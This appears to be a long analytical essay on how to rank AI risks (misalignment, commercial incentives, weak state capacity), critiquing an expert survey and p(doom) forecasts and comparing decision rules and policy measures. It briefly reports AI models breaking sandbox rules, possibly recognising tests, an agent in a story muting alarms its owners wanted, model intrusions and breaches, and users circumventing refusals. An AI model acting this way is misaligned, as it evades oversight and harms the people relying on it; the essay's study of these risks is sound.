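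The financial threshold also weakens one of the study's policy conclusions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. Saeri and colleagues' examples come from dam safety, where the main fear is drowning. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by any such standard, but a 10% chance that automation costs a million programmers a year's pay is a different sort of problem, and the published figures do not separate the two.

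### Causes rated beside their effects

The experts rated causes and effects in the same list. By the study's own definitions, competitive dynamics and governance failure do much of their damage by contributing to other risks on the list. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

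Panellists handled the overlap between risks in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes racing and unsafe releases. Another rated lack of transparency low, reasoning that the other risks already covered its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can produce very different numbers from the same beliefs. If more experts had taken the second, competitive dynamics and governance failure would have scored much lower, even with no change in how dangerous they thought AI was.

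Part of the risk from misaligned AI falls under dangerous capabilities, which the study defines as covering mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure. An expert who feared a takeover by a deceptive AI could therefore have counted it under dangerous capabilities, misalignment or both. Dangerous capabilities is the top-rated risk in the study, so misalignment's fourth place in the table doesn't reflect the whole risk from misaligned AI.

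The categories also match the other two views only loosely. "Competitive dynamics" includes races between states but leaves out a monopolist that neglects harm to strangers. "Governance failure" includes missing laws as well as regulators who lack the staff to enforce existing ones, so the rating does not measure how much of the danger better-funded inspectors would remove.

Because of this double counting, the ratings cannot be added. If the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If the same few events accounted for all the ratings, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated, but they did not ask the experts about the combined chance.

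The questions about responsibility show more clearly how the causes are connected. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition can weaken both developers and governments, because it puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Not everyone on the panel agreed that governments bear so much of the responsibility. One expert compared a regulator to a judge, who holds criminals responsible but is not responsible for their crimes.

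### Experts who chose their own fields

Panellists rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so each row of the table comes from a different group of people. Of the 272 panellists, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 68 in competitive dynamics. Someone who has spent years studying a danger probably knows more about it, but may also have chosen the subject because it seemed alarming. Saeri and colleagues accept that this could have raised the ratings.

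Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Even with mitigation, they gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as weapons and cyberattacks and higher than misalignment. They may be right, since data centres use a great deal of energy and $100 billion is not much compared with the cost of climate change. But nobody asked the misalignment experts about environmental harm, or the environmental harm experts about misalignment, so the comparison depends on both groups using the scale in the same way.

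One question avoided this problem because everyone chose from all 24 risks, picking up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities made up the rest of the top five. Misalignment, competitive dynamics and governance failure were not in the top five.

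The votes were widely spread. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and even the top risk got only about twice that. Still, power centralization ranks near the top in both the specialists' ratings and the whole panel's vote. This lends some support to concerns about gradual disempowerment. It doesn't fit easily with any of the three main views, because concentrated power could result from obedient AI, successful companies and capable governments.

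### Why forecasters give lower numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced far lower figures. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as about 800 million deaths or more. Experts gave a 0.35% chance. The Delphi panel's 17% for misalignment alone is almost 50 times the experts' figure.

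Much of the gap must come from the definitions, since the tournament required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial losses. The averaging method also matters, because the tournament reported medians, which a few very worried people barely affect, while the Delphi study reported means. In the invented example where a fifth of the raters said 65% and the rest said 5%, the mean is 17% but the median is 5%.

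Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked, even when the question is the same. The tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that their panel may be less well calibrated as a result.

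We can't yet conclude that the superforecasters are right, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody has a track record of predicting rare catastrophes decades ahead. Both groups in the tournament also underestimated progress in AI. They thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did in July of that year. The superforecasters were further off than the experts. A forecaster who expects AI to improve slowly will naturally expect little danger from it by 2030.

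Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, because 17% and 2% would both pass. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Its thresholds equate one death with $200 million, while the top of the Delphi scale equates one death with $100,000, so agreement between the two would be partly a coincidence.

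### A disagreement that discussion did not settle

If the two sides disagreed because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long conversation should have brought them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together (Rosenberg et al., *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, 2025). Eleven specialists who were concerned about AI spent weeks debating with eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

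Neither group changed its view much. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point. The disagreement therefore had little to do with what would happen in the next few years.

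Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for two other explanations. The groups disagreed about the more distant future, particularly about how quickly AI would transform the world after reaching human ability. They also disagreed about how to reason about something that has never happened. The sceptics started from the rarity of such disasters and wanted strong evidence before raising their estimates much, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what a more capable system would do.

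The groups agreed much more when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harm, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median estimate was then 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Many of the sceptics thought AI could eventually go badly wrong but expected it to take much longer. A survey that only covers risks up to 2030 cannot measure this disagreement about timing, and leaves out most of the period in which Carlsmith expected the danger from misaligned AI to appear.

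## Why one scale breaks down

A better survey than the Delphi study could cover a longer period, rate extinction separately from expensive accidents, and ask every expert every question. It would still face obstacles from the nature of the dangers and from disagreements about what matters.

### Two invented dangers

Suppose danger A has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people within the next 30 years, while danger B is certain to kill 1 million people every year. A is a little like a takeover by misaligned AI, and B is more like the harm from a badly regulated industry. The usual way to put them on one scale is to calculate expected deaths, which are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Over those 30 years, A's total is 160 million and B's is 30 million, so A looks more than five times as bad.

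The ranking depends on A's 2% chance. Thirty million is 0.375% of 8 billion, so B comes first if A's chance is below 0.375%. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction by 2100. B would kill 78 million people by then, which raises the threshold to 0.975%. The experts' median estimate of 3% would put A first, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would put B first.

The smaller danger can also be the better one to work on. Suppose a given effort could remove either 1% of A, cutting its chance from 2% to 1.98%, or 10% of B. It would save an expected 1.6 million lives if directed at A and 3 million if directed at B. Working on A would do more good only if A's chance were above 3.75%.

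The comparison also depends on the period it covers. If A could not happen in the first ten years because no system was yet capable enough, a government planning ten years ahead would count 10 million deaths from B and none from A. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The Delphi study stopped at 2030. No survey can determine the right end date, because that depends on how far ahead the decision-makers ought to look.

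### Death records and laboratory signs

Danger B's figure could come from records. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* cites the World Health Organization's count of more than a million road deaths a year, about 0.01% of the world's population. Anyone who doubts the count can check hospital and police records, or see whether deaths fall after a country lowers its speed limits. Estimating how many deaths an industry's incentives cause is harder, as the tobacco estimates showed, but those estimates also start from known deaths.

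No AI takeover has happened, so there are no victims to count. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) compares the evidence on misaligned AI with the evidence on climate change. Climate scientists have models with a reasonable claim to validity, and evidence about how earlier temperature changes affected people and other species. Researchers who study misaligned AI rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of today's systems, and guesses about what future developers will want. They also have one natural example of intelligence developing, human evolution, but it differs from AI development in important ways.

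The incidents of 2026 have added to this evidence, though less than the headlines suggested. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that every prominent case involved models in settings meant to test their limits, and compares these cases to test flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. The comparison fits the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards. It fits the Medicare breach less well because that agent was doing ordinary research, though as part of an evaluation.

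More incidents would also give us evidence mostly about the early steps of a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for extinction has to explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere, given that they live all over the world in very different conditions. It does not estimate a probability. Experts in a survey can still give one number for the risk from misaligned AI and another for the risks from commercial incentives and weak state capacity. The two numbers look equally solid in the same table, even though the first summarises arguments and the second summarises records.

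### Risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel notes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He offers an explanation that does not depend on those risks being the worst.

When people first hear about a possible threat to humanity, he suggests, they may reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If they then understood it much better, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Their estimate usually falls for threats they can study closely and stays near 10% for those they can't.

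Suppose there are ten such threats, of which one will cause a disaster and nine are harmless. Researchers can investigate only five, and they find that at least four of these are harmless. The other five stay near the top of the list of worries because researchers could not investigate them, even though at least four of those are harmless too.

The worry can still be rational. The dangerous threat may well be among the five that nobody has understood, so ignoring them would be reckless. Garfinkel thinks someone can consistently prioritize misaligned AI now while expecting that better understanding will show it was not a serious danger, because there is a small chance that it will instead make them much more worried.

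It follows that strong worry about misaligned AI is weak evidence that it is worse than commercial incentives or weak government. But the argument does not always favour the other two causes. Deaths from existing products are fairly easy to study, but a permanent loss of human influence through competition between firms is about as obscure as an AI takeover. The argument also suggests that research into an obscure risk is useful even if the risk turns out to be small, because it could free money for other dangers.

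AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Bostrom's point that an assessment of a small risk can be wrong, and that this possibility often matters more than the assessment. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of danger A at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the chance of A is 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.51%, enough to put A back above B. The 5% and the 10% are also guesses.

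When evidence is this thin, people's risk estimates depend a lot on where they start. Garfinkel says some people seem to start near 50% and ask for reasons to be less afraid, while he and others start low and need an argument to move them up. There is no agreed way to choose between these starting points, so questioning people more carefully would not bring their estimates closer together.

### Deaths, liberty and self-government

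A death count can also leave out some harms completely. Permanent disempowerment, for example, would count as zero deaths if everyone stayed alive.

Let danger C be a 5% chance that people permanently lose self-government without anyone dying. To rank it, we need to know how many deaths would be as bad as that loss. C would equal danger B if the loss were as bad as 600 million deaths, and danger A if it were as bad as 3.2 billion. Governments can at least estimate the value of safety from what people pay for it, but no market shows what people would pay to keep control of their institutions permanently.

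Philosophers call values incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some writers reserve the word for a stronger condition, in which neither of two things is better, nor are they equally good.

People can rank some harms without a common measure. Most would say, for example, that losing self-government forever is worse than a single death. But danger C is only a 5% chance of that loss. To compare it with a harm that is certain, we need to know how much worse the loss would be than the certain harm, and a ranking doesn't provide that.

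Some people may be unable to rank two harms, even as equally bad. Suppose someone cannot decide whether losing self-government is worse than 600 million deaths. If she thought they were equally bad, she would judge losing self-government to be worse once the death toll fell by one. But she would probably still be unsure. If a survey requires her to enter a number, she will enter one, but that number may not describe anything she believes.

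People may also mean different things by losing control of the future. Garfinkel notes that humanity has never really controlled its future, since nobody decided, for example, that farming should replace hunting and gathering. He suggests the worry could be that individuals will have unusually little influence over their lives, that future people will be unusually unhappy with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to take control. Someone might score these three outcomes very differently.

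### How much extinction adds

The figure of 160 million expected deaths for danger A counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If 100 million babies would otherwise be born each year for the next thousand years, that is 100 billion more lives. If each counts as much as a present life, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives, and a 2% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 2.16 billion, 72 times that of danger B. A then ranks first unless its chance is below about 0.028%. The effort that removes 1% of A's risk would save an expected 21.6 million lives, against 3 million for the effort on B, so A again ranks first even by how much good the effort does.

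Many people reject this calculation because they think that killing someone is a terrible wrong, but that nobody suffers a loss if a person never exists. On their view, A stays at 160 million and the effort should go to B. A compromise is to give each future life a fraction of the weight of a present one. In this example, the effort does more good on A if that fraction is above 7%. No measurement of AI could show whether the right fraction is 0, 7% or 100%.

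The weight given to the future also affects how extinction compares with other enormous disasters. A 4% chance of killing 4 billion people produces 160 million expected deaths, the same as danger A, but the survivors could rebuild. Someone who gives future lives full weight would consider A more than 13 times as bad. *Breakthrough Journal*'s essay objects to this emphasis. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out human extinction from nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, of people. The essay argues that a nuclear war started with the help of AI would be unthinkable whether or not anyone survived.

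If the future has no limit, the loss from extinction may be so large that any chance of it above zero outranks every other danger, and evidence about the size of that chance no longer matters. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. They add that even without the wager, a 1% chance of billions of deaths is enough to justify drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, and they respond by questioning the 1% figure.

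### The argument over p(doom)

P(doom) is a single figure for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

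The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a larger group put the chance of one killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The different dates explain part of the gap between the two forecasts, but probably not most of it, because the larger group's figure is much lower even though it also covers smaller catastrophes.

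Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against putting a probability on extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and past impacts. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no tested theory, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure near zero.

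A good record on other questions does not solve this, they argue, because it cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. If the two judged different sets of events of every kind, it would take about a trillion forecasts under one common scoring rule to be reasonably sure who was better. It would take far fewer if both judged the same events and all of them were rare. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook moves a little in this direction by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which people can check.

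AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished under that title in 2026, objects to using p(doom) in policy partly on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and a number without a method behind it doesn't provide that explanation. The 2026 version adds that it supports forecasting in general and doesn't accuse anyone of trying to mislead. It aims to make policymakers understand that p(doom), unlike most forecasts, does not come from a validated method.

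Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. If engineers say only that people are "unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, a space agency can't tell whether they mean 5% or 25%, and it might act very differently on each. He also argues that giving a number does not imply knowing much. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. On his view, anyone who objects that we know nothing about AI and extinction should say 50%. Few people would, because they know some relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

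Refusing to estimate a probability may also just hide the estimate. Suppose an official won't say how likely danger A is and spends the whole budget on danger B. If she wants to maximize expected lives saved and accepts the other figures, she has acted as if the probability of A were below 3.75%. Her colleagues could have disputed that figure if she had stated it.

Alexander seems right that a number is clearer than a vague word, and the official shows that silence isn't neutral. But his two coins show what a single number leaves out. Before betting, it would be worth paying to inspect the biased coin but not the fair one. Similarly, a reader given only "3%" can't tell whether the plausible range is 2 to 4% or 0.1 to 10%. Only the second range includes 0.375%, the point at which A and B change places.

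An accurate p(doom) would do little to settle whether firms, governments or the systems themselves deserve attention first. Harford tells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

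The official can also reply that she was not trying to maximise expected lives. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Whether favouring such policies avoids choosing a probability depends on the rule she uses to decide.

### What three decision rules recommend

Suppose the chance of danger A is plausibly between 0.1% and 10%, with 2% as the best guess. The official can spend her budget on A, on B, or half on each, and half the budget achieves half as much. As before, only people alive today count. In the table, an option's regret is the largest number of additional lives that the best of the three options would have saved, across all probabilities in that range.

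| Option | Expected lives saved if A's chance is 0.1% | If it is 2% | If it is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 8 million | 2.92 million |
| All on B | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Half on each | 1.54 million | 2.3 million | 5.5 million | 2.5 million |

**Expected value.** This rule uses only the best guess, so the budget goes to B. The philosopher John Broome recommends it even for climate policy, where the evidence does not fix the probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values". It also describes the main objection, that the best option under the best guess can be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Here, if A's chance were really 10%, spending everything on B would save 5 million fewer lives than spending it on A.

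Maximin, the simplest rule for guarding against the worst case, picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. It makes A the worse danger at any probability above zero, because 8 billion deaths are more than 30 million. But it doesn't help the official with her budget, because every option has the same worst outcome, in which everyone dies.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) examines a precautionary principle that does decide the matter. The principle rules out whichever of two options is more likely to lead to a catastrophe. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the money goes to A, however small the improvement. Cutting A's chance from 2% to 1.9999%, which would save 8,000 expected lives, would take priority over ending danger B, which would save 30 million.

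Stewart shows that the principle also contradicts another reasonable rule. When two options are equally likely to lead to catastrophe, the principle accepts both. Suppose two policies leave A's chance at 2%, but one makes a lower death toll from B more likely. Since everything else is equal, it seems obvious that only that policy is acceptable. A defender could drop the part of the principle about ties, but Stewart proves a related conflict for a version without it. He also shows that the conflicts remain when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values, which is when defenders say precaution is most useful.

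Some defenders limit the principle instead. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses a version meant only for possible catastrophes, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based on the work of John Rawls. Gardiner applies it when reliable probabilities are missing, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they would give up by being careful. The last condition isn't met in this example, because the official would give up 3 million lives.

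A milder rule considers the whole range of probabilities and picks the option that does best at the least favourable probability. At 10%, the top of the range, spending on A saves 8 million lives and spending on B saves 3 million, so the rule chooses A. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this gives too much weight to the most extreme estimate. If the top of the range were 3% instead, the same rule would choose B, so the decision depends on where someone sets the upper limit.

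*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, separates two reasons for this kind of caution. One is that people don't have precise probabilities and prefer to assume unfavourable ones. The other is that they give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. Better evidence about AI would remove the first reason but not the second.

One approach is to look for an option that does tolerably under every model. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a way of doing this with computer models. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 that compared a carbon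 tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. Its researchers tested the policies in 1,611 plausible futures and looked for a policy that never did much worse than the best alternative. The combination did better than the tax alone under some conditions, for example when energy users differed and could learn about new technologies by adopting them.

In our example, the choice depends on what "good enough" means. If it means saving at least a million expected lives whatever A's chance is, spending everything on B passes and spending everything on A fails. If it means a regret of no more than 3 million, those results are reversed. Splitting the budget passes both tests. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* similarly argues that dislike of risk, or of unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead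 of giving it all to the most promising one.

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that anyone can yet show from experience that robust satisficing works for long-term policy, because its long-term results have not arrived. They also ask whether it covertly reintroduces probabilities, although they think there may be an answer. This worry arises if the official asks which danger is better to work on across more of the plausible range. A is better when its probability is between 3.75% and 10%, which is 63% of the range if every percentage point counts equally. But if the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%, B is better across 79% of the range. She would have to choose between these two ways of counting even without guessing A's probability, and her choice would decide where the money goes.

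## Choosing what to do while the ranking is unsettled

Governments can't wait for everyone to agree on a ranking, because laws take a long time to pass even after they are proposed. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that several American provisions on AI took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. But many decisions would be the same whichever risk is greatest.

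Suppose each harm has only one cause. An official can pay for audits that would prevent 20% of the harm from every cause, or for alignment research that would prevent half the harm from misaligned AI and none of the rest (all figures here are invented). If misaligned AI causes 38% of the harm, and commercial incentives and weak state capacity cause 31% each, misaligned AI ranks first. But the research would prevent only 19% of the total, so the audits are the better choice. The research is the better choice only if misaligned AI causes more than 40% of the harm. If the official can afford both, she doesn't need to know misaligned AI's share.

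### Five measures and the evidence for them

The table shows how five common proposals could act on each danger.

| Measure | Misaligned AI | Commercial incentives | Weak state capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find bad behaviour that the developer missed | Make it harder to release a product with a known fault | Give officials information they lack the staff to collect |
| Incident reporting | Builds a record of how models fail in practice | Removes the advantage of keeping quiet | Shows officials where to look |
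| Liability | Rewards firms for fixing faults that could harm outsiders | Makes firms pay for more of the damage they cause | Lets victims and courts do some of the enforcement |
| Public technical staff | Test models without a financial stake in the result | Check what firms claim about safety | Supply the missing expertise |
| Alignment research | Makes models behave as intended | Makes caution cheaper, if the methods cost little | Gives inspectors better tests |

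Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce either the risk of an AI takeover or the risk of people misusing AI without increasing the other. They think compulsory outside assessments and clearer liability probably qualify. They argue for these measures but don't test them, so evidence on whether the measures work has to come from other sources.

Outside reviewers have found faults, as METR and Redwood Research did in OpenAI's internal system, but finding a fault doesn't show that anyone prevented harm. The terms of an audit also matter, because reviewers who work for the company being audited, like Boeing's authorized representatives, may not pass on bad news.

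The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that reporting helps. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover intrusions by its own models. But a firm can only report what it knows. In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and warned the government 84 days after it happened. Requiring a report within three days of discovery would have reduced the delay to 57 days.

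Liability is harder to assess, since no developer has had to pay for an AI catastrophe. It could also discourage reporting, because a firm that reports an incident gives evidence to people who may sue it. Legislators could counter this by making the penalty for concealing an incident much larger than the damages for the incident.

On a rough comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, which is better funded than its American counterpart, seems to influence developers more. But public technical staff achieve little if nobody listens to them, as the American decision to restrict Anthropic's models showed.

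Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, would extend this expertise to the bodies that check the government. He argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch. He wants oversight bodies to have strong AI models of their own. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person. A government could also let the monitor see secrets it would keep from a human inspector, because operators can erase the monitor's memory afterwards.

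Alignment research has the clearest measured effect of the five. The Mythos models broke sandbox rules much less often after Anthropic trained against that behaviour, though some of the improvement may come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

Audits, incident reporting and technical staff in government are worth having whichever risk one ranks highest. They give outsiders information, and people can support them without agreeing on what it will reveal. Liability is worth having under almost any ranking, but someone who expects a single irreversible disaster will expect little from damages collected afterwards. Alignment research would also help under any ranking, except that it makes AI more useful to people with bad intentions.

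Several imperfect measures can work well together. If three checks each independently miss 40% of dangerous releases, only 6.4% will get past all three. But if every check relies on a test that the model recognises as a test, the checks will tend to miss the same releases, and close to 40% could get through.

### A few trusted hands

Governments could restrict the most capable models to a few vetted companies and agencies. This would keep the models away from criminals and leave fewer copies that could go wrong. But it would also give those companies and agencies a great advantage over everyone else. Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution, and doubts that either extreme would end well.

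He is particularly worried about concentrated power, because AI agents working for a government that persecuted its opponents might never resign or talk to the press, as human officials sometimes do. Citizens and journalists would also find it harder to find out what was happening if only the government and a few companies had the best models.

Barak also doubts that restricting models would make them safe. Companies would still use them to build their successors, and governments would use them for national security, which he considers the riskiest application. If a model is reliable enough for those uses, he argues, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. They would need to monitor its use as well as train it to refuse dangerous requests. Monitoring gives a North Korean intelligence officer a reason not to try an American model, because he would risk exposing his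 whole plan and not just being refused.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument, because it came mostly from an unreleased model. The step from national security to public release is weaker. Barak notes that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT. If one in a million of them wanted to cause mass harm, that would be about 1,000 people, while a laboratory with 1,000 vetted employees would probably have none. He accepts that public release exposes a model to different attacks, but argues that failures are easier to miss in closed settings. He has ties to a company that sells access to its models, although he writes that the opinions are his own.

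The best policy may depend on the kind of misuse. Barak favours wide access to AI for cybersecurity because he expects it to help defenders more than attackers. For example, a hospital that can't afford security staff could use AI agents to install updates and watch its network. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees refusals as a way to gain time to develop vaccines quickly, detect new viruses and screen orders for DNA. Open-source models keep improving, so he doesn't expect restrictions on this information to hold forever.

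Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find a similar conflict over publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's safety training. But publication also lets independent researchers study the model and prevents a few companies from keeping the technology to themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure whether the harm or the benefits would be larger.

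A government can restrict use of a model without restricting scrutiny of it. It could, for example, limit who may use a model for virology while giving auditors, courts and legislators full access to examine it. This would address part of Barak's worry, though citizens would still have weaker models than the state.

### When obedience is the danger

The repair agent in the story muted alarms that its owners wanted to hear. If researchers fixed this so that the agent always did what its owner wanted, an owner could order it to black out a rival's district, and it would mute every alarm.

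Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether current alignment techniques create this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Constitutional AI uses a language model to make these comparisons instead. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, for example to make the model more honest. Developers can also use these methods to make a model less honest or more useful to a dictator. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around these refusals, and a little further training can remove the refusals altogether.

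In principle, a system aligned with everyone's interests could not be misused against anyone, but in practice whoever controls the system can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that a system might share its owners' present aims without following later changes in them, so it could become misaligned when the owners changed their minds. A system that followed every change would be easier to correct, but a malicious new owner could redirect it just as easily.

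They conclude that some influential techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the question speculative. Alignment research could still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that it cut the risk of a takeover from 10% to 4% and raised the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk would fall from 13% to 9%. But if the risk of misuse rose to 10% instead, the total would rise to 14%.

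Some safety research may avoid the conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest work on robustness (methods for keeping a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and on AI control (methods for keeping people safe even if a model is misaligned). Neither directly makes a model serve its owner's aims more closely.

Developers could also build AI systems that recognise a power grab and refuse to help. Barak supports giving AI good character but doesn't want to rely on it. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks benefited civil liberties in the United States, yet he would not want an AI to decide when to leak secrets. A model on a classified network would also have little information about outside events, so it might be unable to distinguish a coup from a lawful operation.

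Much of the work of preventing misuse falls to governments and courts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who supervises them, while a hostile system powerful enough to take over would, by assumption, be beyond anyone's control. Even someone who ranks misaligned AI as the greatest risk has a reason to want stronger public oversight, because successful alignment would make misuse the larger remaining danger.

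### Rules that only large firms can afford

If audits and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion would spend less than 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A rule meant to restrain the largest firms could therefore protect them from competition.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence lets dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law. He does not measure how often this happens.

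A pause in AI development might also protect those already ahead. Barak compares it to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. He adds that if companies had to stop training but could keep selling, they might race even harder for customers before training resumed. He still thinks a pause that outsiders could verify should be an option.

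Exempting small firms would protect competition but leave a dangerous model unexamined if a small firm built it. It would be better to base the rules on what a model can do and have a public institute pay for the audits. A start-up would then lose some time but little money. The institute would need enough staff, since a long queue for audits could hurt a start-up as much as a large bill.

### What each position would choose

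Someone who ranks misaligned AI as the greatest risk would spend heavily on alignment research and on audits of unreleased models. They would also accept tight restrictions on access, because a government might recover from concentrated power but might never recover from a hostile AI system. They might even welcome a market with few developers, since fewer competitors usually make a race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

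Someone who ranks commercial incentives as the greatest risk would start with liability and compulsory reporting. They would distrust any plan that gave a few companies exclusive use of the best models. They would be less enthusiastic about alignment research because they would expect firms to use any safety improvement as a reason to release products faster.

Someone who ranks weak state capacity first would hire inspectors and give them legal access to models before writing many new rules. Their opinion of restricting access to models would depend on whether courts and legislators could supervise the agencies that kept access.

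People who rank misaligned AI, commercial incentives or weak state capacity as the greatest risk could all vote for a law that gave public inspectors access to unreleased models and set a deadline for reporting incidents. They would still disagree about who may use the best models and how much money should go to alignment research.

### Whether one fear crowds out the others

A shared programme like this assumes that people can deal with several dangers at once. Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

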